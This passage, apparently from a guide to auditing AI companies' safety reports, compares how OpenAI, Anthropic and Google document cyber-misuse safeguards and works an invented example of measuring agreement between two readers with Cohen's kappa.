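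The structure of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report closely matches the five questions. The cybersecurity part covers threat models, an assessment against Google's own danger threshold, attempts to draw out the model's full ability, and independent outside testing. A separate chapter on misuse safeguards has one cyber section on coverage and another on resistance to attack. Other sections cover monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

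The capability chapter has a section on outside testing but the safeguards chapter doesn't, so a reader shouldn't count praise from outsiders as confirmation that the safeguards hold. "Coverage" in a chapter like this may well mean the range of harmful requests that the safeguards respond to, rather than the share of products and users they protect. A safeguard could do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic's section on "cyber harm coverage" should be read with the same distinction in mind.

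Google also staged the release, giving the model to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Limiting access is a real safeguard, but only until the model is open to the public.

The headings show what Google chose to measure, but the reader needs the results to reach a verdict. For Gemini 4 Argon, the verdict depends on how the share of harmful cyber requests that got past the safeguards compares with the share the model would have answered without them. If the section reports both figures and the gap is large, the risk is at least "partly mitigated". If the section gives only a general assurance, the risk is "named only". Google's row in the record should stay open until the reader has copied in those results.

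### The three records

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk appears | Critical cyber rating for GPT-6.2 | Cyber chapter of the system card, outside the scaling policy | Cybersecurity part of the Gemini 4 Argon report |
| Safeguard | Refusal training, classifiers, later detection | Classifiers on Fable, vetting for Mythos | Misuse safeguards, account enforcement, trusted access |
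| Duty to apply it | Yes, with a standard in words | Weak | Check the framework in force at release |
| Test result | 91.5% refusals on GPT-6 Astra, then a decline on GPT-6.2 | No critical jailbreak found on Fable 5.1 | To copy from the section on resistance to attack |
| Coverage | Looser for approved defenders | Looser for verified organisations; code searches open to all | Defenders first |
| Outside confirmation | Strong on capability, thin on cyber safeguards | External tests of version 5.1 | A section on capability |
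| Verdict | Partly mitigated | Partly mitigated | Open |

The two identical verdicts conceal different weaknesses. OpenAI could improve its position with a better test result, while Anthropic mainly needs a firmer promise.

### Checking the verdicts with a second reader

Several of these judgements could have gone the other way, so it helps to have a second reader repeat the exercise with the same documents and five questions, without seeing the first reader's answers. Both readers should write down the passage they based each answer on before choosing a verdict.

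Suppose two readers do this for 20 listed risks, using only "mitigated" and "named only" to keep the arithmetic simple. These are invented results:

| | Second reader: mitigated | Second reader: named only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: mitigated | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| First reader: named only | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 15 of the 20, or 75%. Some of that is down to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it, using how often each reader gave each verdict:

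chance agreement = (9/20 × 8/20) + (11/20 × 12/20) = 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51

kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so these readers were about halfway between the two. That is usable but not impressive, and close to the agreement Wang and her co-authors reached when they scored the White House commitments. With only 20 risks, the figure is also very rough, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 0.9.

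The correction matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose both readers had marked 18 risks "named only" and disagreed on the other two, each calling a different one mitigated. They would have agreed on 90% of the risks, but chance alone would have given 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero. High agreement on a document full of boilerplate may only mean that both readers wrote "named only" out of habit.

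The five disagreements are the most useful part of the exercise. The readers should settle them by comparing the passages they wrote down, not by averaging or deferring to whoever is more senior. Sometimes one reader will have missed an appendix, which is easy to fix. In other cases, both will have read the same words but applied different rules. On Anthropic, for example, one reader might accept test results from version 5.1 as evidence about 5.2, while the other rejects them. They could agree that results from an earlier model can support "partly mitigated" but never "mitigated on the evidence shown". They would then have to apply this rule to all 20 risks, because it might also change some of the ratings they had agreed on.

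Some disagreements will remain because the company's wording allows two readings. The readers should then record the lower verdict, note the dispute and quote the phrase that caused it. The company can remove the doubt by rewriting the phrase.

The five disagreements split 3 to 2 in direction, which suggests no pattern. If all five had gone the same way, one reader would probably be stricter than the other, although chance alone would produce a 5 to 0 split about one time in 16. The readers should publish their first-round figures of 75% and 0.49 whatever they change afterwards, because agreement after a discussion will be close to 100% and will mostly measure how willing they were to compromise.
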